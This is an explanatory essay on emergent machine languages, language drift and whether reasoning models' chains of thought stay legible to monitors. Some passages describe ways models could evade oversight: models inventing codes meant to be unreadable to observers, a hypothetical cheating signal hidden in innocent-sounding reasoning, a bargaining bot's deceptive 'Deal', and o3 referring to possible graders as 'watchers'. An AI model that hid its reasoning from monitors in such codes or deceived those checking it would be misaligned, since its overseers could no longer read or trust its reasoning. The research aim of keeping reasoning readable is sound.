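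To find out what the symbols meant, the researchers grouped the objects by the symbol that the sender used most often for each. They checked how well the groups matched 20 human categories, such as mammals and weapons. With the best design, the sender used 58 of its 100 symbols, and 46% of objects belonged to the most common category in their group, compared with 19% expected from random assignment. With another design, the sender used only two symbols, apparently for something like living and non-living things, yet the sender and receiver still won 99% of games. Two symbols can be enough because the receiver only ever chooses between two photographs, so near-perfect success revealed little about how rich or human-like the vocabulary was.

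The symbols became more readable when the sender spent half of its training learning the English names of objects. Lazaridou and colleagues replaced each symbol with the corresponding English word and asked people which of two photographs it referred to. People chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although few of the photographs clearly showed anything the sender had learned to name. For example, the sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people asked chose the right picture. People could partly read this code only because some of the sender's training had used human words.

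Other researchers were reporting readable codes at the time. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested what it took to produce one. They used 64 objects that varied in colour, shape and style, with four values for each. An answering network saw the object, and a questioning network had to find out two of its features, such as colour and shape. Each network sent one symbol per round, for two rounds. The researchers trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

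| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers round one | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Such a code has no pair for an object the networks have never needed to describe. The second set-up had one question symbol for each feature and one answer symbol for each value, so a systematic code would have been easy to build. But the networks developed a code in which the second answer could be understood only in combination with the first.

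Readable structure appeared only when the researchers limited the answerer to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The answerer could then no longer give a symbol one meaning in the first round and another in the second. When the question was about colour, for example, symbol 1 always meant "blue".

Reasoning models have a huge vocabulary and can reread everything they have written, so their situation resembles the first row more than the last. A reward for correct answers would probably not lead them to invent a systematic language. But they already have one from pretraining, and the results on new objects suggest a reason to keep it, because a model that works on varied problems needs expressions it can recombine in new situations.

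Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, also found that varied tasks helped. Their agents moved around a simulated flat world with coloured landmarks. Each had a private goal, which might require another agent to go to a landmark or look at it. The agents had up to 20 symbols and developed separate ones for actions, landmarks and one another. They combined these into messages, such as the symbol for "go to" followed by the symbol for "blue". Mordatch and Abbeel credit this partly to training on many different tasks and partly to a penalty on large vocabularies.

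The penalty worked by making established symbols cheaper than rare ones. For each symbol sent, the agents received a reward equal to the logarithm of

(times the agents have used this symbol) / (α + total symbols used − 1)

where α is a constant. With α at 1, a symbol that accounts for 50 of the 100 uses so far earns about −0.7, while one that accounts for a single use earns about −4.6. Agents therefore did better to combine a few common symbols than to keep a special one for every situation.

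A length penalty has nearly the opposite effect, because it discourages combinations and favours special terms. So developers who want short reasoning text are not applying the pressure that made these agents' language easy to analyse.

The agents' language had some features of telegraphic writing. When the world contained only one landmark, or allowed only one kind of action, the agents developed no symbol for it, because it was clear from context. They also tended to send the action first. An agent that received "go to" could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it learned which one to visit.

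Mordatch and Abbeel could work out what the symbols meant by watching what the agents did after each message. A monitor can sometimes do the same with reasoning text, for instance when a strange phrase regularly comes before a particular tool call. But much of a model's reasoning leads only to more reasoning, so a monitor has no visible action to compare it with.

### Why the messages were so long

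Networks rewarded only for success don't necessarily save effort. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had networks communicate about 1,000 abstract items. The items varied in frequency roughly as words do in human languages, with the most common coming up in 13% of rounds and the rarest a thousand times less often. Messages could contain up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. The table compares the average message length, weighted by how often each item came up, with the length in letters of common English words.

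| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Networks with no length penalty | 29.4 |
| Networks with a length penalty | 7.2 |
| English words | 3.7 |
| Shortest possible code | 2.3 |

Without a penalty on message length, the most common items had the longest messages, the reverse of Zipf's law of abbreviation. The networks also repeated the same symbol within messages. To find the cause, the researchers examined untrained networks. Untrained senders did not favor long messages, but untrained receivers could distinguish long, repetitive messages more easily. Since the sender was not penalized for long messages, training adapted the code to the receiver.

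With the penalty, the most common items had the shortest messages, as in human languages. But fewer training runs succeeded, and when the penalty was too large, the networks never learned to communicate.

In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) tested which parts of the long messages the receiver used by replacing one symbol at a time with a random one and checking whether the receiver's answer changed. In messages of almost 30 symbols, only about three affected the answer, and these were at the very end.

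The researchers then tried to shorten the messages with a penalty per symbol of accuracy⁴⁵ / 10, which is about 0.0009 at 90% accuracy and 0.064 at 99%. This let the networks experiment with long messages until their code worked. By itself, the penalty had almost no effect. The useful symbols came at the end of each message, so shortening the messages lowered accuracy, which made the penalty negligible again.

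The messages became shorter when the researchers also made the receiver "impatient", meaning that it guessed after every symbol and the reward was higher the earlier it was right. The useful symbols moved to the front of the message, and the sender could then drop much of the padding after them. The average message, counting every item equally, fell from 29.6 symbols to 5.5, almost exactly the average length of common words in the four human languages tested. Even then, only 60% of the symbols affected the answer.

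Rita and colleagues conclude that efficient codes need pressure on both sender and receiver. That may be too general, since Chaabouni and colleagues had already shortened messages considerably with a constant penalty on length and no pressure on the receiver. Pressure on the receiver may be necessary only when the length penalty disappears as soon as accuracy drops.

Developers of reasoning models often apply the length penalty only to correct answers, which similarly weakens the penalty when accuracy falls. A model normally answers only after it has finished reasoning, so it resembles the patient receiver. To imitate an impatient one, developers could ask for an answer at several points in the reasoning and reward the model for being right early. Without pressure of this kind, the reasoning could keep a lot of padding, especially if the decisive step usually comes last.

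The penalty made the networks' messages about four times shorter, but it didn't make them easier or harder for an outsider to learn. The 1,000 items had no features in common, so no code for them could be systematic. An outsider would have needed the complete list of messages and meanings with or without the penalty.

Efficiency doesn't always require an explicit penalty. Silvi found that artificial agents rewarded only for communicating successfully tended to prefer efficient number systems, which balance having few roots against having short numerals. But some of the artificial systems that score best on this measure are unlike human ones, because they switch between bases and are therefore irregular. Silvi's later experiments suggest that human number systems are regular because regular systems are easier to learn. A code that no one new ever has to learn would lack this pressure to be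 regular.

### Agents that already know English

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained networks to bargain in English. They collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so the researchers had it practise against a copy of itself and rewarded it for the points it won.

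Updating both copies of the negotiating model moved their conversations away from human language. Keeping one copy fixed prevented this, because the other had to keep negotiating with a partner that used words as people did. Training also returned to imitating the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates.

With these precautions, the language changed only slightly. The network's perplexity on human messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, which means it predicted them worse by about 0.1 bits per word. Its average score against the imitation network rose from 5.4 points to 7.1, and to 8.3 when it also simulated the rest of the conversation before choosing a message.

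These stronger bargainers still wrote mostly fluent sentences, but they sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the network had learned that human negotiations often ended soon after such words, and used them to get its own offer accepted. The words had lost part of their meaning, though the sentences were still grammatical.

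The experiment with two changing copies is worrying for reasoning text because the same network writes and reads that text. Every update changes both writer and reader, so no fixed partner keeps the meanings stable. The KL penalty discourages unusual words, but it doesn't measure whether a separate reader still understands them. However, the 2017 networks were tiny and knew English only from a few thousand conversations about hats and balls, so their language habits were much weaker than a modern model's.

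### What the press got wrong

The experiment became famous for an exchange that is not in the paper. In the version on the Poetry Foundation's news page, a bot called Bob writes "i can i i everything else", and Alice answers "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" several more times. British newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its robots after they invented a language, and one asked whether machines were taking over.

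Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage irresponsible. According to Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017), he objected that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as shutting down an AI. Other researchers had already been studying invented codes for years. Batra's team wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language usable.

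Some of the corrections were too dismissive. The Register wrote in *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) that the bots were "hardly speaking in a language". Fortune (2026), by contrast, describes the text as an efficient shorthand in which repeating "i" could show how many items a bot wanted. That reading is plausible, but the repetition could also have carried no information, like most of the symbols in the long messages that Rita and colleagues examined. They tested which symbols mattered by changing them and observing the receiver's response. The same test on the bots' messages would have shown whether the number of repetitions mattered.

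### Drift in a middle language

Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela studied the problem more directly in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019). One network translated French into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations. The researchers then trained them together and rewarded them only for the quality of the German. The German improved, but the English moved far from ordinary English.

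An invented example shows how this could help the networks. French *enseignante* and German *Lehrerin* both mean a female teacher, but English "teacher" doesn't show the person's sex. If the first network wrote "teacher teacher" for a woman and "teacher" for a man, the second could always choose the right German word, but an English reader would see only a careless repetition.

The English in this experiment closely resembles reasoning text, because it comes between a problem and a graded answer and isn't graded itself. One difference is that the two translators were separate networks and had to learn each other's habits. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that rewarding likely English sentences helped preserve grammar, while tying the sentences to pictures helped preserve their meaning. Researchers later used a similar translation game to test seeded iterated learning, a remedy that repeatedly trains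 fresh copies on a drifting network's output.

### Three kinds of drift

Grammar and meaning can therefore drift separately. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Angeliki Lazaridou, Anna Potapenko and Olivier Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. The invented examples below assume a game in which the target picture shows a dog on a beach and the other shows a dog on a sofa.

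| Kind of drift | Message | What has changed | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Dog beach beach the on | The message is no longer grammatical English | Measure how probable it is under a model of ordinary English |
| Semantic | There is a cat on a beach | The message is fluent, but its literal meaning doesn't fit the target | Compare it with the picture |
| Pragmatic | There is a dog | The message is fluent and true, but the receiver has learned to take it as meaning the beach picture | Ask a person, or a receiver that did not train with the sender |

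Pragmatic drift is the hardest to notice. "There is a dog" is true of both pictures, so a person could only guess which one the sender meant. The sender and receiver use the sentence to convey more than its literal meaning. This can happen because the two networks adapt to each other, even if neither the grammar nor the literal meaning of the words changes.

The bargaining network's false "Deal" is closest to semantic drift, since the words no longer matched its actions. Pragmatic drift would occur in reasoning text if a model wrote "This is a standard case" only when it had found a way to cheat. The sentence might be true every time, and a monitor would have no reason to question it.

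Most of the strange passages that developers have reported from recent models show structural drift or words with obviously unusual meanings, but these kinds of change are also the easiest to find.

### Codes that language models invent on request

Language models can invent codes without further training. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) used only prompts to get models that handle images and text to play a signalling game with ten pictures at a time. The pictures were flags, photographs or computer-drawn scenes of simple solid shapes.

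OpenAI's GPT-4o often invented a word, such as "Surfdog" or "Laptopcat", when it was the sender and had to describe a picture in a single word of ordinary language. It did so for 46% of flags, 14% of photographs and 64% of the computer-drawn scenes. Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model, never invented a word in this test. GPT-4o almost never did when the limit was two words, so new vocabulary was common only under an extreme limit. A length penalty in training is usually more gradual and leaves a model other ways to save tokens.

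The researchers next asked the models to design an efficient code. GPT-4o's receiver identified 89% of flags from descriptions of about ten characters in the new code, compared with 79% from ordinary language of similar length. Many of the new words were blends that a person could partly guess, such as "Snowswoop". However, the study counted words and characters rather than tokens, so the new words, like DeepSeek V3.2's abbreviated animal names, might save nothing under a length penalty.

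In a third condition, the sender had to design a code that an observer would not understand. One model described a photograph of someone hitting a baseball outdoors as "Hum-Neb-Act-Hit-Out-Vel-Kri", where three syllables stood for colours. The table shows how often different models identified the right flag from GPT-4o's covert messages. Random guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

| Reader | Had the sender's dictionary | Made its own dictionary | Didn't know there was a code |
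|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |

All three models could use the code once they had the dictionary (first column), so their much lower scores without it were mainly due to missing knowledge, not a lack of skill. In the second column, the reader saw the same pictures as the sender and designed a code independently. GPT-4o did far better than the others, presumably because two copies of a model tend to make similar choices. This result, which involved no training to share a code, supports the concern that a copy of a reasoning model may understand text that other readers can't.

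Fifteen people also tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's messages, without a dictionary. They chose correctly 85% of the time from plain English, 43% from the efficient code and 31% from the covert one. GPT-4o scored 97%, 71% and 53% under the same conditions. Some of the drop from plain English to the efficient code may be due to brevity alone, because the English descriptions could have five words and the efficient ones only one. The covert messages had the same five-word limit as the English ones, so their low score is better evidence that the code itself was hard to read.

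These experiments show what models can do when asked to invent a code, but not whether they would invent one in ordinary training. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may be better at both inventing and deciphering codes.

*When LLMs Develop Languages*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the idea to reasoning. Several language-model agents propose compact systems of symbols and test them on problems. The method keeps the systems that lead to correct answers with fewer tokens. For each new question, another model chooses one system, combines several, or allows more reasoning if the question is hard. Across several sets of problems, the method used about a sixth to a third as many tokens as ordinary written reasoning, with similar accuracy. The systems only had to be readable to the models, and the researchers deliberately did not consider whether people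 could read them.

It isn't clear that the invented symbols are better than terse English. The short drafts in Xu and colleagues' experiment used familiar words and algebra, and also saved most of the tokens on school arithmetic with a small loss of accuracy. The two studies used different models and problems, so a fair test would use both methods on the same model and compare accuracy at the same number of tokens. If terse English did equally well, a length penalty would do little to push a model toward a code that outsiders can't read.

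The ICML method selects for correct answers in few tokens, much as outcome-based training with a length penalty does. The main difference is that its agents set out to invent codes, while in ordinary training a model would have to try out a new system of symbols by chance. The model is more likely to produce clipped sentences and short labels, because they already appear in the human text it learned from.

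## Change that brings no gain in efficiency

Languages also change in ways that save no effort. American English has been moving from "sneaked" to "snuck" and from "dived" to "dove", although the old and new forms have the same meaning and number of syllables. Reasoning text could likewise pick up strange words that make it neither shorter nor more accurate. A length penalty would not explain such words, so removing it would not get rid of them.

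### Neutral drift, semantic drift and spandrels

Neutral drift is change by chance alone. Ventura, Plotkin and Roberts (2022) define it as any unbiased randomness in how people acquire, process or produce language. For example, a child who hears "snuck" more often than "sneaked" by chance may also say it more often and pass on the imbalance, even if nobody prefers either form. Under selection, people favour one form, for instance because it is easier to learn.

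The word "drift" has other uses. *Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023) notes that linguists who follow Edward Sapir may use it for change in a consistent direction, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here. Machine-learning researchers often use it for any movement away from human language, whatever the cause.

Semantic drift is a gradual change in a word's meaning, as when "awful" went from meaning "full of awe" to "terrible". The term does not imply a particular cause, which could be chance or a need for shorter expressions.

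In architecture, a spandrel is the roughly triangular space beside the curve of an arch, a by-product of building the arch. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed the word for traits that accompany useful ones without being useful themselves. In reasoning text, a spandrel is a word or habit that spreads because it accompanies good reasoning.

| Kind of change | Length of the text | Accuracy of the answers | Direction |
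|---|---|---|---|
| Driven by efficiency | Shorter for the same content | The same or better | Similar in separate training runs |
| Neutral drift | No consistent effect | No effect | Different in separate training runs |
| Spandrel | The same or longer | No effect | Rises with the useful habit it accompanies |
| Semantic drift | No effect by itself | No effect by itself | Depends on the cause |

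### Chance and selection in human languages

Reali and Griffiths (2010), in *Words as alleles*, connected neutral drift in language with a standard model from genetics, the Wright–Fisher model. Alleles are alternative versions of a gene, much as "sneaked" and "snuck" are alternative forms of a verb. In its simplest version, the model works like this:

1. Speakers use one of two forms in a proportion p of cases.
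2. A learner hears N examples, drawn at random.
3. The learner uses the two forms in the proportions heard, and the next learner learns from that speech.

A learner who hears N examples typically ends up with a proportion that differs from p, the proportion in the speech they learn from, by about √(p(1 − p)/N). If p is 0.5, the difference is about 16 percentage points after 10 examples and 1.6 after 1,000. Each learner starts from the last one's proportions, so nothing pulls the frequency back to its earlier value, and one form eventually disappears.

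The model in *Words as alleles* reproduces three known patterns without any selection. The first is the S-shaped curve of many new forms, which spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again. The second is the distribution of word frequencies, and the third is the relationship between how common a word is and how likely it is to die out.

Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, used the Wright–Fisher model to test whether chance could explain real changes. They took 36 verbs with two past-tense forms from a collection of more than 400 million words of American English, dated from 1810 to 2009. For each verb, they compared the changes in the forms' frequencies from one period to the next with what chance would produce. Chance should be about as likely to raise a form's frequency as to lower it, while selection pushes it mostly in one direction.

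The researchers could reject pure chance for only six verbs. For four of them the irregular form was becoming more common ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove"), and for two the regular form was ("weaved" and "smelled"). One or two of the six are probably mistakes, since the researchers estimate a false-discovery rate of 30%. Chance could explain most of the other changes, including the moves from "spilt" to "spilled" and from "burnt" to "burned", which other linguists had described as a trend towards regular verbs.

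Selection did not always make the language simpler or shorter. "Dove" gained ground as people began to drive cars and wrote "drove" more often, and "quit" replaced "quitted" as "hit" and "split" became more common. The researchers suggest that speakers copied the pattern of the rhyming verbs. A consistent direction of change therefore rules out pure chance but doesn't prove that the change is efficient.

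Selection can also be too weak to have much effect. Newberry and colleagues measure its strength relative to chance by multiplying N by s, the advantage of the favoured form. The product was about 31 for "lit" and less than 2 for "knit". Rhyme probably favours "knit" over "knitted" too, but chance influenced the outcome far more.

Chance and selection can act on the same change at different stages. English speakers once asked "Say you?" and now ask "Do you say?" Newberry and colleagues could not reject chance as the explanation for "do" in questions, but they found selection for it in negative statements and commands, such as "You do not say." They suggest that "do" became common in questions by chance, and that speakers then extended it to other sentences for consistency.

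*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018), a reply to this work, warns that the result for an individual word can depend on how researchers divide the texts into periods. AI developers have an advantage over researchers studying English, which has only one history, because they can train the same model several times with different random seeds and see which changes recur.

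### Whether common words keep their meanings longer

Chance should affect rare words most, because people hear fewer examples of them. Among the verbs whose changes best fitted pure chance, Newberry and colleagues found weaker random drift in the more common ones.

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, reported a similar pattern for meaning. They represented each word by a vector based on the words that appear near it, and measured how far the vector moved from one decade to the next. "Broadcast", for example, moved away from "seed" and "scatter" and towards "radio" and "transmit". Across six collections of text in four languages, common words moved more slowly than rare ones. The researchers suggested that people may be more likely to use a rare word in a new way by mistake, or less willing to accept a new use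 of a common one.

Much of this pattern seems to come from the way change is measured. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) shuffled snippets of twentieth-century English fiction between decades, so that no word could change its meaning from one "decade" to the next. Rare words still appeared to change more. The correlation between frequency and change was −0.747 in the shuffled text and −0.748 in the real text. A rare word's vector is based on fewer examples, so random variation moves it further.

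A small real effect may remain, because in a fuller statistical model frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) describes the question as still open.

Researchers who track meanings in reasoning text will face the same problem, because many of the strangest words are rare at the start of training. They could use the same control by shuffling traces from different stages of training and checking how much apparent change remains.

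### The vocabulary of o3

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues reported that the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 as in ordinary web text. "Disclaim" and "illusions" were also far more common than normal. The model used these words more when answering science questions than in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

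*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reports that "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning on science questions as in human text, and 6,943 times as common in its reasoning on alignment tests. If people wrote "marinade" once in ten million words, o3 would write it about once in 1,200 words of reasoning about science.

Counts like these show that the strange published excerpts are not just a few unlucky samples, but they don't measure whether the words help the model.

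Other words changed their meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed o3 through part of the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities, before any safety training. At first, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used these words more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to someone or something that might be grading or monitoring it from outside the task.

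The researchers had to read many traces to notice this because, while a word like "overshadows" immediately looks wrong in a mathematics problem, "watchers" and "scoreboard" can fit into a sensible sentence.

Part of the shift may be a change of topic. The model also reasoned more about grading and monitoring as training went on, so any word that could refer to a grader would do so more often. Similarly, "court" refers to tennis more often in a sports magazine than in a law journal, though it has the same meanings in both. Researchers could check this by giving the model tasks that involve a real scoreboard at several stages of training and seeing whether it still uses "scoreboard" in the ordinary way.

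"Redwood" is a clearer case. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised a test but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya doubt that this was always a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests they examined, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In the test where the word was most common, it appeared about once in 2,900 tokens.

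People broaden names in the same way, as when many British speakers call any vacuum cleaner a hoover. Broadening a name doesn't need to save effort, and "Redwood" is no shorter than "test". "Watchers" could save effort if it replaces a phrase such as "anyone who may be checking this".

The most famous passages from o3 repeat words, as in "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that o3 learned to write this way because it is more efficient than English, since an efficient writer would have no reason to repeat a word. The commenter compares this style to language drift.

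Schoen has since found that the repetition and the changes in meaning came at different stages of training. The strange words became more common, and some took on new meanings, during the reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. To Schoen's surprise, the extreme loops came almost entirely with later safety training, in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning.

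The loops and the new meanings therefore probably have different causes. Rewards for correct answers may explain how "watchers" changed, but they don't directly explain why o3 wrote "disclaim" ten times in a row. Fine-tuning may have amplified a weaker habit the model already had.

### How reward can entrench idle words

Outcome-based training gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing to the outcome. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins some important games in red socks and wears them to every important game afterwards.

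An idle word can become more common simply because the reasoning around it does, in which case the word is a spandrel. Suppose a model checks its units in 5% of attempts and writes "illusions" after a fifth of these checks, so the word appears in 1% of attempts. If checking units leads to correct answers, training might raise the share of attempts with a check to 80%. "Illusions" would then appear in 16% of attempts, although the model is no more likely than before to write it after a check.

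Chance can also strengthen the habit itself. After a successful attempt, training makes "illusions" more likely to follow a check if the model wrote it there, and less likely if the model wrote something else. When the word has no effect on the answer, these updates cancel out on average, but they may not in any one run. A few successes that happen to contain the word can make an occasional habit frequent, just as a few chance examples can tip a learner towards "snuck". If the model comes to write the word after every check, training has no attempts without it left to reinforce.

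Luck has the most effect when few attempts succeed. In DeepSeek's algorithm, if 8 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.9, and training applies that advantage to every word in the attempt, whether or not the word makes sense.

Meta may have seen this happen in CWM, a model it trained to write code. In a passage quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's post, Meta writes that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes less common early in reinforcement learning. It can increase again later, "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". This happened especially in software engineering tasks with many steps, which leave a model plenty of room to write nonsense on the way to a correct result. Meta mentions the finding only in passing, and the passage doesn't show that the gibberish was useless.

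A length penalty discourages idle words, but like the preference for "knit", it may be too weak to overcome chance. It has the most influence on problems the model always solves, so idle words should last longest on hard problems.

A related idea is vestigial reasoning, meaning useless patterns that training leaves in the text. The name suggests something that once worked, like the eyes of blind cave fish, whereas a spandrel never had a use. For instance, a model might learn early in training to write out every step of a multiplication, and keep doing so after it can multiply internally.

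Jose suggests that the strange words in illegible reasoning may contribute nothing through their meaning, but that the model may have come to depend on their presence, perhaps because each token gives it another round of computation. Removing them would then lower accuracy a little. Jose adds that such a drop would be hard to interpret, because a text with its usual words missing is also unlike anything the model normally processes.

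### Six explanations and how to separate them

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning text, and several may operate at once. The table shows five of them.

| Explanation | What the strange text is | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| New, better language | A more efficient way to reason | Removing the text lowers accuracy a great deal |
| Spandrels | Idle words that accompany good reasoning | Removing it has little or no effect |
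| Context refresh | Filler that helps the model out of a rut | It comes in long blocks, and removing it lowers accuracy somewhat |
| Natural drift | The result of random change | Training the model to avoid it costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting habits | A clash between two learned procedures | It appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

The remaining explanation is deliberate concealment. If it were correct, strange words should be more common where people are likely to be checking the model's behaviour, but "marinade" is less common there.

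Researchers could test whether strange words in the reasoning text are part of a new language or are spandrels (by-products with no function) by deleting them and measuring how much accuracy falls. Any deletion makes the text unfamiliar to the model, which could itself lower accuracy, so they would also need to delete an equal number of ordinary filler words, such as "okay" and "well", from other copies of the text. If both deletions lower accuracy by the same small amount, the strange words probably don't help the model reach its answers.

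1a3orn suggests another test, based on word frequencies. In human languages, these roughly follow the Zipf–Mandelbrot law, in which a word's frequency is proportional to 1/(rank + b)ᵃ for constants a and b. A new language should follow the law, while spandrels need not. But random typing follows it too, so a text that passed the test might still mean nothing.

The idea of context refresh comes from people taking a walk when they are stuck. A model can do something similar by writing something else, which leaves its repetitive reasoning further back in the text. In one trace, o3 repeated "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, then wrote "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back." and returned to the question.

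Researchers could distinguish context refresh from a new private language and from spandrels by replacing such a block with different nonsense of the same length, and by deleting it. If the block refreshes the context, other nonsense should work about as well, but deleting the block should hurt performance. If it contains reasoning in a private language, both changes should hurt performance. If it is a spandrel, neither change should have much effect.

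Two findings count against context refresh as a general explanation. A model that can break up its own repetition by calling a tool should need less filler, yet Meta saw gibberish increase especially in software engineering tasks, where models normally use tools. The extreme loops in o3 also appeared with safety fine-tuning, not with the reinforcement learning that would have rewarded the model for escaping repetition.

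Repeated training runs could help show whether a model's reasoning text changes because the new language is more efficient or only by chance. If efficiency drives the change, the text should become shorter in every run, with new terms for the same kinds of things, even if the terms differ between runs. Chance changes should vary from run to run and bring no gain in efficiency.

1a3orn thinks natural drift can't be the whole explanation, because training a model to keep to human language seems to make it somewhat less accurate. DeepSeek, for example, found that its reward for keeping to one language slightly worsened R1's performance. This is weak evidence about words like "overshadow", since DeepSeek's reward discouraged mixing languages but not odd English.

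Spandrels and natural drift can both leave useless words in the text, but in different places. A spandrel should appear mostly near some useful step and become more common as that step does. A word that spread by chance need not appear near any particular step, and it might have died out in another training run. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by recording what comes just before each strange word at successive stages of training.

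Conflicting habits can combine normal actions in the wrong way, as when a distracted person puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. If they cause a model's strange writing, a question that combines two unrelated subjects should produce more odd text than separate questions on each, and practice should reduce the problem. Spandrels should instead become more common with practice. The evidence so far is mostly against conflicting habits. The strange words in o3's reasoning increased during training and were common on science questions, and Claude Mythos 5 wrote its worst text near the end of training, on a card puzzle it had practised many times.

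The cause may also change over time. 1a3orn suggests that a strange word could begin as a spandrel, spread further because it helps the model leave unproductive lines of thought, and finally become part of its reasoning. "Do" may also have begun as an accident and later become useful. Deleting a word from a finished model's traces would show only whether the model needs it now, so researchers would have to repeat the test at several stages of training to learn how the word became established.

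## What keeps a language readable to outsiders

English has been changing for centuries, yet newcomers can still learn it and strangers can still use it with each other. Three pressures help keep human languages usable by outsiders. Learners have to pick up the language from limited examples, listeners have to understand it, and in some trades an authority sets rules for how people speak or write. Each of these pressures has a rough counterpart in AI training.

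### New learners

Linguists study the effect of new learners through iterated learning, a chain in which each person acquires a language from the previous person's output. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, ran four chains of ten people. The language consisted of labels for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. Each link in the chain worked like this:

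1. The learner studied about half of the pictures with their labels. The first learner's labels were random strings of syllables.
2. The learner wrote a label for all 27 pictures, including the unfamiliar ones.
3. Those answers became the language that the next learner studied, with a new random half held back.

The participants thought they were copying the language as well as they could. By the end of some chains, people reproduced their predecessor's labels perfectly, even for pictures they had not studied. The languages had become easier to learn by losing words. Each began with 27 and ended with between two and five. In one of them, *tuge* came to mean anything moving horizontally and *poi* anything moving in a spiral. A newcomer could learn this language quickly, but nobody could use it to say which of the nine horizontal pictures they meant.

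In a second experiment, when a label applied to several pictures, the researchers showed it to each learner with only one of them during training. The final languages kept between 12 and 23 words and still became easier to learn. In one chain, nearly every label had one part for colour, one for shape and one for movement, so a learner who knew the parts could name a picture they had never seen.

Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues (2015) replaced this artificial filter with conversation in *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure*. As Kirby (2017) explains in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, pairs of people learned labels for three shapes with four textures, then took turns describing them to each other. The researchers then taught one partner's labels to a new pair, while other pairs continued with the same partners. The table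 combines these results with those of the first experiment.

| Pressure on the language | What it became | Learnable from a few examples | Distinguishes the meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New learners only | A few words with broad meanings | Yes | No |
| Communication only | An unrelated word for each meaning | No | Yes |
| Both | Reusable parts for shape and texture | Yes | Yes |

The participants already spoke languages with reusable parts, which might have influenced them. But computer-simulated learners with only a general preference for simple systems produced the same three results.

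Within a single training run, reasoning text is under much the same pressure as the language of the pairs who played without newcomers, because the model has to keep its meanings distinct and nobody has to learn the language from scratch. However, those pairs started with random labels and changed them very little, whereas a reasoning model starts with English, which already has reusable parts. The experiment shows that use alone doesn't create structure, but it leaves open whether use alone would destroy structure that already exists.

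### Learning from an earlier model

In 2020, Yuchen Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift by adding new learners to the training of neural networks. Their method, seeded iterated learning, starts with a "student" network trained on human language and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher for a while on the task reward, which improves its results but lets its language drift.
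3. Have the teacher produce a set of example messages.
4. Train the student briefly to imitate those messages.

The student has little time to learn, so it should pick up the teacher's regular, useful changes more readily than its accidental ones. Lu and colleagues tested this on a signalling game and on the game in which networks translate French into German by way of English. The language drifted less than with the usual methods, and the networks did better at the tasks.

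Developers do something similar when they fine-tune a new model on an earlier one's traces, but this is a much weaker filter. In the computer simulations that Kirby reviews, structure evolved faster, up to a point, when each learner saw less of the language. A language of arbitrary labels can survive only if learners see nearly all of it. Drawings showed a similar effect in an experiment where each person copied the previous person's copy of an abstract drawing. The drawings became simpler down the chain when people had to draw from memory, but they changed without losing complexity when people could keep the drawing they were copying in view.

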